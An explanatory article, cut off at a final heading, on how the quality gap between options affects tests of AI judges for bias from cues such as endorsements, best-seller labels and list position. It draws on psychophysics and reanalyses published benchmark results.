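# Controlling the quality gap between options when testing AI judgment for bias

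## What is the quality gap, and what does it have to do with bias?

When an AI model chooses between options, the quality gap (or margin) is how much better the best option is than the next-best one, on some stated scale. The gap largely determines how hard the choice is. It also affects whether a test will reveal that something irrelevant is swaying the model, so people who test models for bias try to control the gap.

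In a hiring task, a job might require a certain education, relevant experience and particular skills. If one candidate meets all three criteria and another meets two, the quality gap is one on a scale that counts criteria met, and a model asked for the best candidate should pick the first. Adding a line to the weaker résumé saying that a CEO recommends this person leaves the gap unchanged, because the candidate still fails the same criterion. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, ran this experiment on small pools of candidates. The endorsement cut the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, from 83.5% to 41.5%, while the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, fell only from 80% to 74.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the set-up is still a useful example.

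Accuracy here is the share of tasks on which the model picks the best option. The endorsement is a cue, a feature added to an option and meant to leave the option's quality unchanged. Bias is the systematic shift in choices that a cue causes. Tang and colleagues call the added feature "bias", but separating the two helps because a cue can fail or backfire. When they gave a weaker candidate a note of urgency, such as a competing offer from Google, all four main models they tested became more accurate, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

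The words "meant to" matter in that definition because a cue might be real evidence of quality. A recruiter could rationally give some weight to a CEO's recommendation of a candidate, for example. Tang and colleagues simply stipulate that their cues leave quality roughly unchanged. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) are more cautious in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study of shopping agents. They say that they measure a seller's influence on the model, and that influence alone does not prove an irrational bias.

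A judge is an AI model asked to choose between options or to score them. Judges cost less than human raters, and developers rely on them heavily. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the area, developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, to select machine-written training data, and to guide reinforcement learning, where the judge's preferences determine which outputs become more likely. A biased judge can therefore pass its bias on to the next model. Other judges choose on a user's behalf. A research agent decides which papers are worth reading and a shopping agent decides which headphones to recommend, and often nobody checks the options they rejected. Sellers have an interest in how shopping agents choose, and Buecheler and colleagues compare a cue that sways the agent to a hidden discount, because it makes a product easier to sell without changing its price.

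Researchers knew about several such biases before anyone carefully controlled the quality gap. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for longer answers regardless of quality, for the first or last answer shown, and for the model's own outputs.

### The choice curve

A judge does not always give the same answer to the same question, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Its answers can also vary between pairs of candidates with the same quality gap, because the pairs differ in other ways. The useful measure is therefore the probability that the judge picks the better option, estimated over many repeats and many pairs.

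Plotting that chance against the quality gap gives a choice curve, which psychologists call the psychometric function. It is typically S-shaped, flat at both ends where the answer is obvious and steep in the middle where the options are close. Experimenters first drew such curves for lights, tones and weights, but Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, points out that the same curve applies to a lender deciding on a loan or a doctor deciding on a treatment. Zhang derives the S-shape from the assumption that telling similar cases apart takes effort. Under this assumption, a chooser with more at stake distinguishes between cases more finely, which makes the curve steeper.

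For a choice between two options, with a cue attached to the worse one, a simple version of the curve is:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sD − b)))

Here, D is the quality gap, s is the judge's sensitivity, or how steeply the chance of choosing the better option rises as the gap grows, and b is how strongly the cue sways the judge. Without a cue, b is zero, and a judge facing two equally good options picks each half the time.

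The formula is easier to handle in log-odds. The odds of an outcome are its chance divided by the chance of its opposite, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1. Even odds have log-odds of zero. Written this way, the whole curve straightens out:

log-odds of choosing the better option = sD − b

Each extra unit of gap adds s, and the cue takes away b.

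Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge has a sensitivity of 2 per criterion and the CEO's endorsement has a pull of 1.5. With a gap of one criterion and no endorsement, the log-odds of picking the better candidate are 2. That makes the odds about 7.4 to 1, so the judge picks the better candidate 88% of the time. If the CEO endorses the weaker candidate, the log-odds drop to 0.5, and the judge picks the better candidate 62% of the time.

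The effects of the quality gap and the bias cancel when sD equals b, which makes the log-odds zero. This happens at D = b/s, here 0.75 of a criterion. At this gap, called the parity point, the judge picks each option half the time. If the better candidate is ahead by less than that, the endorsed one usually wins. No actual pair of candidates is 0.75 of a criterion apart, but an experimenter can raise a price in steps as small as needed, which is one advantage of using price as the scale.

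The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest gap that a judge detects at a set rate, usually 75% in a choice between two options. That rate is midway between guessing and certainty, and it is also the score of a judge that spots the difference half the time and guesses the rest. In the running example, the JND is 0.55 of a criterion, the gap at which the log-odds without a cue reach 1.1. Experimenters often find the JND with a staircase procedure, which narrows the gap after correct answers and widens it after errors. They have to leave the cue out, because with the endorsement in place the same judge needs a gap of 1.3 to score 75%, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the judge was bad at telling candidates apart.

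The word "noticeable" can also mislead, because two options can look different without differing in quality. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives the example of two copies of a picture, one blurred and one speckled with noise. Anyone can see that they differ, but they may be equally far from a perfect picture, and that distance is what matters when judging quality. Similarly, two essays can have hardly a sentence in common and still have a quality gap of zero.

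Other work on AI judges uses similar formulas. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) models the log-odds that a judge prefers one model's answer to another's as the difference in the two models' abilities, plus terms for position and for the judge's affinity with each model. Buecheler and colleagues describe their shopping agents with a formula that takes the pull of a cue and subtracts price sensitivity times the price gap.

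The simple version assumes that a cue shifts the curve sideways without changing its steepness. That assumption can fail, and it did in the shopping experiments. Without any cue, each percentage point of extra price lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1. When that product also carried a strong best-seller claim, the drop was about 0.3. The claim made the product more attractive and also went with a much weaker response to price. No single value of s therefore works for every condition, but an experimenter can still locate the parity point by finding where the measured curve crosses one half, as Buecheler and colleagues do.

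### Ceilings and list positions

Percentages become uninformative near 100%. With a gap of three criteria, the invented judge picks the better candidate 99.8% of the time, or 98.9% when the endorsement favors the worse one. The endorsement influences the judge as strongly as before, but a test with a hundred such pairs would probably miss the effect. This loss of information is called a ceiling effect, and it occurs when nearly every answer is correct or one option is nearly always chosen.

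Choice rates can hide differences in how strongly two cues sway a model, even when the options are equal in quality. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o pairs of closely matched products at the same price and added one sentence to one of them. GPT-4o chose that product about 100% of the time when the sentence claimed it was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, and also when the sentence said that each unit has a serial number printed on its housing. Judged by choice rates, the two sentences are equally persuasive, which is hard to believe. Their effects soon diverged when the researchers raised the price of the product with the added sentence.

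Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk convert the share of judgments favoring one option into a distance on a quality scale, where a 75% share equals one unit. A 50% share is a distance of zero, and a 91% share is a distance of two. By the same conversion, a third unit raises the share only to about 98%, and a fourth to 99.7%. A unanimous verdict converts to an infinite distance, which is certainly wrong, but the right distance can't be determined from the data. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise comparing things similar enough that judges sometimes confuse them.

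The order of the options creates a different problem. If a test always lists the endorsed candidate first, a preference for endorsements will look identical to a preference for the first option. Counterbalancing solves this by showing each option equally often in each position. Buecheler and colleagues counterbalanced both the cue and the order. Each product carried the cue equally often, and the product with the cue came first in half the trials. They ran six trials for each of the four combinations of cue placement and order, which gave 24 trials for every pair of products at every price.

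Counterbalancing the order of the products was necessary because the models favored whichever came first. GPT-4o recommended the first-listed product in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the cue was weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the first product about 97% of the time, so it was hardly comparing the products at all. Yet when its choices are averaged over both orders, each product wins about half the trials, which looks like indifference between them. Counterbalancing stops a position habit from favoring one option, but it can't reveal what the judge would prefer without the habit. A 50% share therefore means little unless the two orders are also examined separately.

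### Where the idea comes from

These ideas come from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner founded in 1860. Sensations can't be measured directly, so in *Elements of Psychophysics* Fechner proposed measuring them through the increases in a stimulus that go with increases in sensation. He started from Weber's law, named after the physiologist Ernst Weber, which holds that how large a change feels depends on its size relative to the original stimulus. Going from 10 units to 11, for example, feels like the same step as going from 100 to 110. Adding up such steps gives a sensation that grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

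Dzhafarov and Colonius found two derivations of this result in Fechner's text, neither of which uses just-noticeable differences (JNDs). Fechner is often said to have derived it by counting JNDs and treating them all as equal steps, but he regarded that counting as an approximation, acceptable when the just-noticeable fraction is small.

Weber's point still matters when choosing a scale for the gap. Twenty dollars is a third of the price of a $60 pair of headphones but a tenth of the price of a $200 pair. Buecheler and colleagues used headphones in roughly that price range and state their price gaps as percentages.

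Fechner's method needed a stimulus that an instrument could measure, which ruled out the quality of an essay. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by Louis Thurstone in 1927, removed that requirement. People who compare the same two items on different occasions do not always give the same verdict. Thurstone supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the item with the stronger impression on a given occasion wins. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse the order of the items. The share of verdicts in favor of one item therefore gives the distance between them without any physical measurement. The method worked for handwriting, school compositions and opinions on public disputes as readily as for weights.

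Thurstone assumed that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. The formula given earlier instead uses a logistic curve, as does a later model by Bradley and Terry. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider the difference minor. At a gap of two JNDs, the probability of choosing the better option is 91% with the bell curve and 90% with the logistic curve.

Thurstone also saw that lopsided verdicts are poor evidence of how far apart two options are, and proposed giving them less weight. Under his scheme, a comparison that splits 55 to 45 counts nearly nine times as much as one that splits 99 to 1.

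### Too wide and too narrow

Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to AI judges and describe how a test can fail if the gap is too wide or too narrow. In their example of too wide a gap, a Nobel-winning paper is compared with a gibberish manuscript, and a capable model will pick the paper no matter what endorsement the gibberish carries. The model then appears robust, but the test has established only that it can recognize gibberish. In their hiring task, widening the gap from one criterion to two was enough to make the cues almost harmless to GPT-4o.

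The gap can also be too small. If neither option is better, there is no right answer, and Tang and colleagues argue that choices then become too random to separate bias from noise. They therefore require the best option to beat every rival, but by no more than a small fixed margin, which is one criterion in the hiring task.

The warning about narrow gaps seems too strong as stated. A tie makes accuracy useless as a measure, because there is no correct answer, but the cue's effect can still be measured. When D is zero, the invented judge picks the endorsed candidate 82% of the time instead of 50%, a larger shift than at a gap of one criterion. Buecheler and colleagues deliberately match their products and still get clear results by repeating each choice many times, counterbalancing, and counting how often the cued product wins.

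## How can a strong bias leave accuracy almost unchanged?

A cue with the same pull in two tests can change a quarter of a judge's answers from right to wrong in one test and almost none in the other. Suppose the worse of two options carries a cue with a pull of 1, which always subtracts 1 from the log-odds of a correct choice. The table below converts that subtraction into accuracy, which is what most tests report. The left column gives sD, the judge's sensitivity times the quality gap, which equals the log-odds of a correct choice without the cue.

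| sD | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 |

(The losses come from unrounded figures. In the top row neither option is better, so "accuracy" there is the share of choices that go to the option without the cue.)

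The cue's pull is the same in every row, but someone who measured accuracy correctly would report a severe bias if they tested the judge at sD = 0.5 and a minor one if they tested it at sD = 4.

The loss is largest when sD is half of b. The cue then moves accuracy from above 50% to equally far below it, across the steepest part of the choice curve. For weak cues, the loss is about p(1 − p) × b, where p is the accuracy without the cue. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.02 at 98%, so the same weak cue lowers accuracy roughly thirteen times as much at 50% as at 98%.

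Ranking cues by points lost can put them in the wrong order when they are tested at different quality gaps. A cue with a pull of 3, tested at sD = 6, lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 95.3%, a loss of 4.5 points. A cue with a pull of 0.2, tested on two equally good options, lowers the choice share from 50% to 45%, a loss of 5 points. The second cue ranks as stronger, although its pull is one-fifteenth as large.

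Counting mistakes instead of correct answers makes the bias a little easier to see. A pull of 1 multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 2.7 in every row of the table. In the bottom row, mistakes rise from 1.8% of cases to 4.7%, which sounds more serious than a 2.9-point drop in accuracy. But in a hundred such pairs, that is only about three extra mistakes, which could easily be chance.

### A benchmark with a narrow gap

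Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, BiasRecBench, to keep judges away from the flat part of the curve. They call their limit on the gap the ε-bound (epsilon-bound) and apply it to every weaker option:

0 < S(best) − S(weaker) ≤ ε

Here S is an option's quality score, usually the number of criteria it meets, and ε is the widest gap allowed.

Real data seldom contain a set of options that fits such a rule, so most of the competing options are synthetic. Tang and colleagues start with a good option from an existing dataset and have Claude 3.7 Sonnet write weaker alternatives and revise them until they fit the rule, which produces a pool of about five options. They then pick one of the weaker options at random and add a cue to it, either by appending a stock phrase or by having Claude rewrite the text. They don't test Claude itself, because models tend to favor their own writing.

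The benchmark has 200 cases in each of three domains, and the quality score means something different in each:

- In paper review, the score comes from the ratings of human reviewers. The best option is an accepted paper rated above 7, and its rivals are borderline rejections rated between 5 and 6.
- In shopping, the criteria are the requirements in a customer's query, such as brand, material or color. The best product meets all of them and each rival misses one.
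- In recruitment, the criteria are the education, experience and skills of the earlier hiring example, and each rival misses one.

The rule limits the number of differences but not their importance, so a gap of "one" varies in size across domains and even within a single domain. Lacking the preferred color is a smaller defect than lacking the required experience, and a paper rated 8 is three points above one rated 5.

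It also depends on the best product being labeled correctly. In one example from the paper, a customer searches for a stainless steel deep frying pan. The product labeled as best is a 12-inch pan with three-layer construction, and DeepSeek-R1 picks it. When a rival pan gains the badges "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller", DeepSeek-R1 switches to the rival and mentions the badges in its reasoning. But the rival is 5.5 inches high and sold as a deep frying pan, which is what the customer asked for. If the two pans are about equal, or the rival is better, the switch is still evidence that the badges mattered, but it's not a mistake.

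Tang and colleagues report accuracy with and without the cue, and how often the model picks the option carrying the cue. They also report the robustness rate, which is the share of cases in which adding the cue leaves the model's choice unchanged. A switch from a wrong answer to the right one lowers this rate as much as the reverse. In the recruitment task, the accuracy of a small Llama model from Meta rose from 44.7% to 64.0% when a note of urgency was added to weaker candidates, while its robustness rate was only 40%. Some of those switches may also have been random, and a second run without any cue would have measured that randomness.

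### What the cues did

The table shows how cues suited to each domain changed the accuracy of the four main models, in percentage points.

| Cue on a weaker option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: prestigious lab or award | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
| Paper: popularity, such as 12,000 GitHub stars | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Paper: text rewritten to boast | 0.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
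| Product: famous brand | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Product: best-seller label | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Product: flash sale or low stock | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Candidate: CEO's recommendation | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Candidate: elite school or employer | −10.5 | +0.5 | −10.0 | +6.5 |

Claims of prestige and popularity lowered accuracy the most, while boasting in the text of a paper hardly lowered it. Simpler cues that would fit any domain, such as moving a weaker option to the start or end of the list or padding its description, mostly lowered accuracy by a few points at most. An irrelevant remark was harmless in some domains but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 29 points in recruitment.

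The row on elite schools and employers is the hardest to interpret as bias. Education and experience are two of the three criteria, so a résumé rewritten to include a degree from MIT and a leadership job at Google may actually be better.

The paper has some errors in its numbers. The text lists a 32.5-point loss from prestigious affiliations for Gemini 3 Pro, but in the tables that loss is Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 38 points. With the best-seller label, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 55.5%. That is a loss of 28.5 points, but the paper lists it as 24.5. The table above uses the accuracies themselves.

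Accuracy without any cue varies from row to row. For Gemini 3 Pro in recruitment, it is 91.0% in the list-position comparison and 56.5% in the irrelevant-remarks comparison. The cue-free pools should be equally hard whichever cue is added later, so something else probably differed between those runs. Each row still compares a model with itself, but comparing one cue with another is risky when accuracy without a cue differs by 34.5 percentage points.

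Differences in starting accuracy also complicate comparisons between models. Prestigious affiliations lowered GPT-4o's accuracy the least, by 10 points (from 94% to 84%), compared with 17 points for DeepSeek-R1 (from 85% to 68%). In log-odds, though, the shift was about 1.09 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but these results give no reason to call GPT-4o the more resistant.

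### Widening the gap by one criterion

To test whether the narrow gap mattered, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the recruitment task with weaker candidates who met only one of the three criteria, so that the best candidate led by two criteria.

With a gap of one criterion, a recommendation from a CEO lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%. With a gap of two, accuracy was 98.5% without the recommendation and 99.0% with it. Tang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a wide gap can mask a bias.

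The advice to keep the gap narrow is sound, but "mask" implies that the bias remains at full strength when the gap is wide, and the accuracies alone don't establish that. The recommendation may influence GPT-4o just as much as before, with accuracy too near its ceiling to show the effect. Alternatively, GPT-4o may give weight to a recommendation only when the résumés are close in quality, so the bias is actually weaker when the gap is wide.

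To compare these explanations, we can assume that the pull is constant and calculate the accuracy we would expect at the wide gap. The recommendation lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 73.5%, which in log-odds is a drop from 1.73 to 1.02, or about 0.71. At the wide gap, GPT-4o started at 98.5%, or 4.18 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.71 gives 3.47, or a predicted accuracy of 97.0%.

So even if the recommendation had as much influence as before, accuracy should have fallen by only 1.5 points, or three cases in 200. Instead it rose by one case. That four-case difference from the prediction is too small to support much of a conclusion.

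The same calculation works for the other cues in the ablation that clearly hurt GPT-4o at the narrow gap. One of them is a distraction, an irrelevant remark such as, in paper review, an author's promise to donate grant money to save polar bears.

| Cue | Accuracy at a gap of one | Shift in log-odds | Cue-free accuracy at a gap of two | Predicted accuracy with the cue | Observed accuracy with the cue |
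|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO's recommendation | 85.0% → 73.5% | 0.71 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Irrelevant remark | 85.0% → 71.5% | 0.81 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Elite school or employer | 85.0% → 78.0% | 0.47 | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Padded description | 85.0% → 78.5% | 0.44 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If the irrelevant remark's pull were the same at every quality gap, we would expect between three and four extra mistakes, but there were none. Across all four cues, we would expect about ten, but the net number was zero. These results somewhat favor the view that the pull weakens as the gap widens. They would be worth taking seriously if they came from four independent experiments, but the same model made the same kind of choice each time, apparently on much the same cases.

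### Did the bias shrink, or just become invisible?

The data also contradict the prediction's assumption that GPT-4o has the same 98.5% chance of choosing correctly in every case. Under that assumption, a second run would produce mistakes on different cases. But when the irrelevant remark was added to one of the wide-gap candidates, the robustness rate was 100%, meaning all 200 choices stayed the same, including the three wrong ones. GPT-4o apparently gets three cases in the wide-gap set reliably wrong and the other 197 reliably right.

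How many of those 197 a constant pull would overturn depends on how many were close calls for GPT-4o, which the 98.5% accuracy doesn't show. If none were close, the recommendation could pull just as strongly without changing any of them.

When the quality gap was narrow, many choices were close calls, and the recommendation had a clear effect. It changed 27 of GPT-4o's 200 choices, and the published percentages imply that all 27 moved to the recommended candidate. Of these, 23 moved from the best candidate and four from another weaker candidate. Random variation would also have moved some choices away from the recommended candidate.

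Without any cue, GPT-4o made 30 mistakes at the narrow gap, and in 26 of them it chose the candidate that would later receive the recommendation. This is odd because that candidate should have attracted closer to a quarter of the mistakes if Tang and colleagues picked it at random from about four. But the pattern makes the two-option formula a fair approximation, since nearly every choice was between the same two candidates.

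Mixing easy and hard cases also affects the size of the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the pairs have log-odds of 4 without the cue, the other half have log-odds of 1, and the cue lowers each by 1. Overall accuracy falls from 85.7% to 72.6%, much like GPT-4o's, but the log-odds calculated from those two averages fall by only 0.81. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In a logistic model, averaging over one influence can change the apparent strength of another, even if the two are unrelated. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of how to correct AI rankings for option order, discusses this effect in AI judges. The figure of 0.71 for the CEO's recommendation therefore probably underestimates its effect on individual cases.

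Other reasonable choices also change the prediction. In the main results, GPT-4o's accuracy without the recommendation is 82.0% rather than 85.0%, although the condition should be the same. If we start from 82.0%, the shift is about 0.50, and the predicted damage at the wide gap falls to two cases.

The ablation does not show whether the bias shrank or only became undetectable. It covers one model and two gaps, and the wider gap is so wide that both explanations predict nearly the same result. The pull may also not be constant, since cues can change a judge's sensitivity as well as shift its choices, as they did for Buecheler and colleagues' shopping agents. However, a cue that makes a judge less sensitive should reduce accuracy more at a wide gap than a constant pull would, and GPT-4o showed no sign of that.

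GPT-4o is easy to sway when candidates are close, whether or not the pull fades as the gap widens. If the pull is constant, a more impressive endorsement or several cues at once could lead a model that passed the wide-gap test to choose a candidate who meets two fewer criteria. If the pull fades, the model's choices between candidates that far apart are harder to sway than the narrow-gap result suggests.

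### The same puzzle in people

Psychologists have studied a very similar question with better data. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, a bias called the truth effect. Measured in percentages, the effect is largest for statements people are unsure about and small for those that are plainly true or plainly absurd. One explanation is that people rely on familiarity only when they lack knowledge. Another is that repetition makes every statement more plausible by the same amount, but the increase is hard to see when nearly everyone already agrees.

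Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, compared these possibilities using experiments whose statements ranged from implausible to plausible. They fitted four models to the individual answers. In one, repetition added a constant amount. In the others, its effect grew with plausibility, grew with implausibility, or peaked for statements in the middle. Assuming that all four models were equally likely beforehand, the constant model had a probability of 98% in an experiment with 80 statements and 99.6% in a second experiment.

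This means a bias can look as if it depends on uncertainty when it is the same everywhere, though it doesn't show that CEO recommendations have a constant effect on GPT-4o. Data from many levels of difficulty can distinguish a constant bias from one that depends on uncertainty. An earlier analysis of the 80 statements looked only at where the effect peaked, and Aktepe and Heck calculated that this method would often have failed to tell a constant effect from one that peaked in the middle. The recruitment ablation has only two points on a curve, which is even weaker evidence.

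The expected drop in accuracy depends on the scale on which the bias is constant. Aktepe and Heck found a constant effect on the probit scale, which uses a bell curve where log-odds use a logistic one. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle but differ in the tails, where the wide-gap cases are, so an effect that is constant on the probit scale looks larger at the extremes when converted to log-odds. If the recommendation's pull on GPT-4o is constant on the probit scale, accuracy at the wide gap should fall to about 96.1%, which means nearly five extra mistakes instead of the three expected if the pull is constant in log-odds. The ablation doesn't favor either scale.

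### Other hiring tests

The difference between narrow and wide gaps also appears outside BiasRecBench. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. Two AI models wrote the résumés, and the nine models tested could decline to choose.

Accuracy rose quickly as the gap widened. On résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 83% of pairs at a gap of one qualification, 93% at two and 98% at three. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, went from 50% to 74% to 86%. A gap that suits a test of one model may be useless for another, because one extra qualification can bring a strong model close to perfect accuracy while a weaker model still has plenty of room to get worse.

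Castleman and colleagues also added signs of race and gender, such as an award from a professional association for Black women. When the candidates were equally qualified, the right response was to decline to choose. The models wrongly picked white men in 14% of such pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When one candidate was better qualified, error rates were similar across groups.

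Demographic signals had little chance to show up in the results for unequal pairs, so we can't conclude that these signals matter only between equal candidates. For the typical model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were refusals to choose, which Castleman and colleagues' measure counts as errors in favor of the weaker candidate. Models rarely picked the weaker candidate, and a difference between groups in those few cases would hardly change the total.

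### Better judges, warnings and training

Like a wide gap, a judge's greater capability can hide a bias, because accuracy depends on sensitivity times the gap (sD). Imagine two judges with the same pull of 1 toward whichever option comes first. On the same pairs, the less sensitive judge has an sD of 1 and the more sensitive one an sD of 3. Moving the better option from first place to second lowers the less sensitive judge's accuracy by 38 points, from 88% to 50%, but lowers the more sensitive judge's by only 10, from 98% to 88%.

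*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight AI judges, found that more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957. A small Qwen model from Alibaba changed 32% of its verdicts, while models from the Chinese company MiniMax changed between about 12% and 15%. The audit reports this as an association and does not claim to have found the mechanism. Part of the explanation could be that, for better judges, more pairs of answers fall on the flat part of the curve. Those judges might still be as easy to sway as weaker ones on answers that they find hard to separate.

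Tang and colleagues compared an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-14B, with a counterpart trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The reasoning model was usually more accurate, with or without cues, but the cues didn't consistently affect it less. In paper review, prestigious affiliations lowered its accuracy by 21 points, against 27 for the ordinary model. In recruitment, the CEO's recommendation lowered it by 12.7 points, against 3.3, and in shopping, the best-seller label lowered it by 21, against 16. Measuring the drops in log-odds gives the same ordering in all three domains, so a higher starting accuracy doesn't explain it.

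Tang and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a warning that told GPT-4o to check claims of authority, ignore popularity and prestige, and judge options by their actual qualities. In recruitment, the loss caused by the CEO's recommendation fell from 8.5 points to 2, and the loss caused by elite schools and employers fell from 10 to 1. In shopping, the best-seller label still caused a loss of 8.5 points, down from 19.5. Tang and colleagues report only the losses for the warning, so we can't tell whether it also raised accuracy without cues. If it did, the ceiling would account for some of the improvement.

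The effect of training is easier to assess because the results include accuracy both with and without the recommendation. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the two 14-billion-parameter models on 50 recruitment cases with written explanations of the right choice, then tested them on the other 150. The reasoning model's accuracy without the recommendation rose only from 81.3% to 82.0%, while the loss caused by the recommendation fell from 12.7 points to 5.3. The shift in log-odds roughly halved, from 0.69 to 0.33, so the ceiling can't explain the smaller loss. Training did not help with every cue. An irrelevant remark lowered the model's accuracy by 13.3 points before training and 16.7 points after.

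## How can the gap between two options be measured?

A test that controls the quality gap between two options needs a scale to measure it. Evaluators have counted the criteria each option satisfies, compared prices or ratings, used human reviewers' scores, asked groups of people to vote, and compared the win rates of the AI systems that produced the two answers. None of these methods measures quality directly. They differ in whether equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in quality, and in who decides which option is better.

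| Scale | Do equal steps mean equal differences in quality? | Who decides which option is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria satisfied | Only if every criterion matters equally | Whoever writes the list |
| Price | Equal in money, not in quality | Nobody has to, if the products are otherwise alike |
| Reviewer scores, star ratings | Not reliably | Reviewers or customers |
| Share of people who prefer an option | No, though converting to log-odds helps | The people who vote |
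| Win rate between systems | No, for the same reason | Whoever judges the contests, often an AI model |

(Item calibration works differently: it estimates how hard each task is from the responses of many judges.)

### Criteria, prices and scores

Counting criteria is easy, but a plain count like the one Tang and colleagues use is crude because it gives every criterion the same weight. Unequal weights would help, but researchers would have to justify them.

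Quality tiers have the same problem. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of product choices by AI models, described five versions of each product, from budget to luxury, and offered the models neighboring tiers in pairs. The better product in a pair cost between 1.4 and 3.5 times as much as the other, with a median of 2.2. An AI model made up the prices, so they are poor evidence of what the extra quality is worth, but their spread is a reason not to treat all one-tier gaps as equal.

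A price gap can be measured in dollars, a fixed unit, and if two products are otherwise alike, the cheaper one is the better buy. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of one of their two matched products by up to 26%. A higher price makes the deal worse but doesn't change the product itself, so a price gap strictly measures a difference in value for money.

This works as long as the model treats a higher price only as a drawback. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also treat price as a sign of quality. A 10% premium would then make the product a worse deal but make it seem better made, so the model would respond to a smaller gap than the experimenter intended. Raising the price without any cue measures the net effect of the two but can't separate them. Price also can't be used to measure the gap between essays.

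Subtracting one star rating or reviewer score from another may not accurately measure the gap in quality between two options. Going from 4.5 stars to 5 may take a much bigger improvement than going from 2 to 2.5, and an average of four ratings is much less reliable than an average of four thousand.

In a clearer example from peer review, AI reviewers found a gap of about one point harder to detect near the top of the rating scale than near the middle. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the median paper rating was 4.0 for rejected papers, 5.33 for papers accepted as posters, and 6.5 for papers accepted as talks. The two gaps are nearly equal, but the three AI reviewers gave clearly different ratings only to rejected and accepted papers, and none distinguished posters from talks. The second difference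 may be subtler, or the AI reviewers may value different things.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. *DeepInstructor* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate research ideas, compares 112,001 pairs of ICLR reviews, each pair about the same paper. The two scores were the same in 34% of pairs, two points apart in 46%, and at least four points apart in 20%. These figures imply a standard error of at least 0.8 points for the average of four reviews, and at least 1.1 points for the difference between two such averages.

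In Tang and colleagues' paper-review task, the best paper can lead by barely more than one point. If their reviewers disagree about as much as ICLR's, a new panel would quite often reverse the ranking of the closest pairs, and some of the choices counted as a judge's mistakes would be reasonable opinions.

### Human votes

Instead of scoring each option, people can simply say which of two they prefer. As Thurstone saw, the share of votes gives a distance. The Bradley–Terry model gets it by taking log-odds:

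quality gap = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

Equal steps on this scale mean equal changes in the odds that a voter prefers A, but not necessarily equal changes in value. For example, people might spot a spelling mistake as reliably as a fatal error in an argument, even though the fatal error is much worse.

A split vote is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the options are equally good or that the voters want different things. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, includes a case in which three people preferred answer A and four preferred answer B. All seven found A warmer and B more direct. The formula turns their votes into a gap close to zero, even though they all saw clear differences between the answers. Answer A was also cut off partway through, which may have bothered some voters more than others. An AI judge that picks A every time in such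 a case could consistently prefer warmth, and it would be odd to call that preference noise or error.

Small panels make the gap even harder to measure. When seven voters split 4–3, true support for the winner could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

When raters' tastes vary widely, their votes are a weak guide to how hard a pair is. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Any two people agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time. It did better on pairs where people agreed more, but the correlation was only 0.30 and came mainly from pairs the AI itself had rated far apart. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement among raters tracks the gap between the options.

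### Win rates between systems

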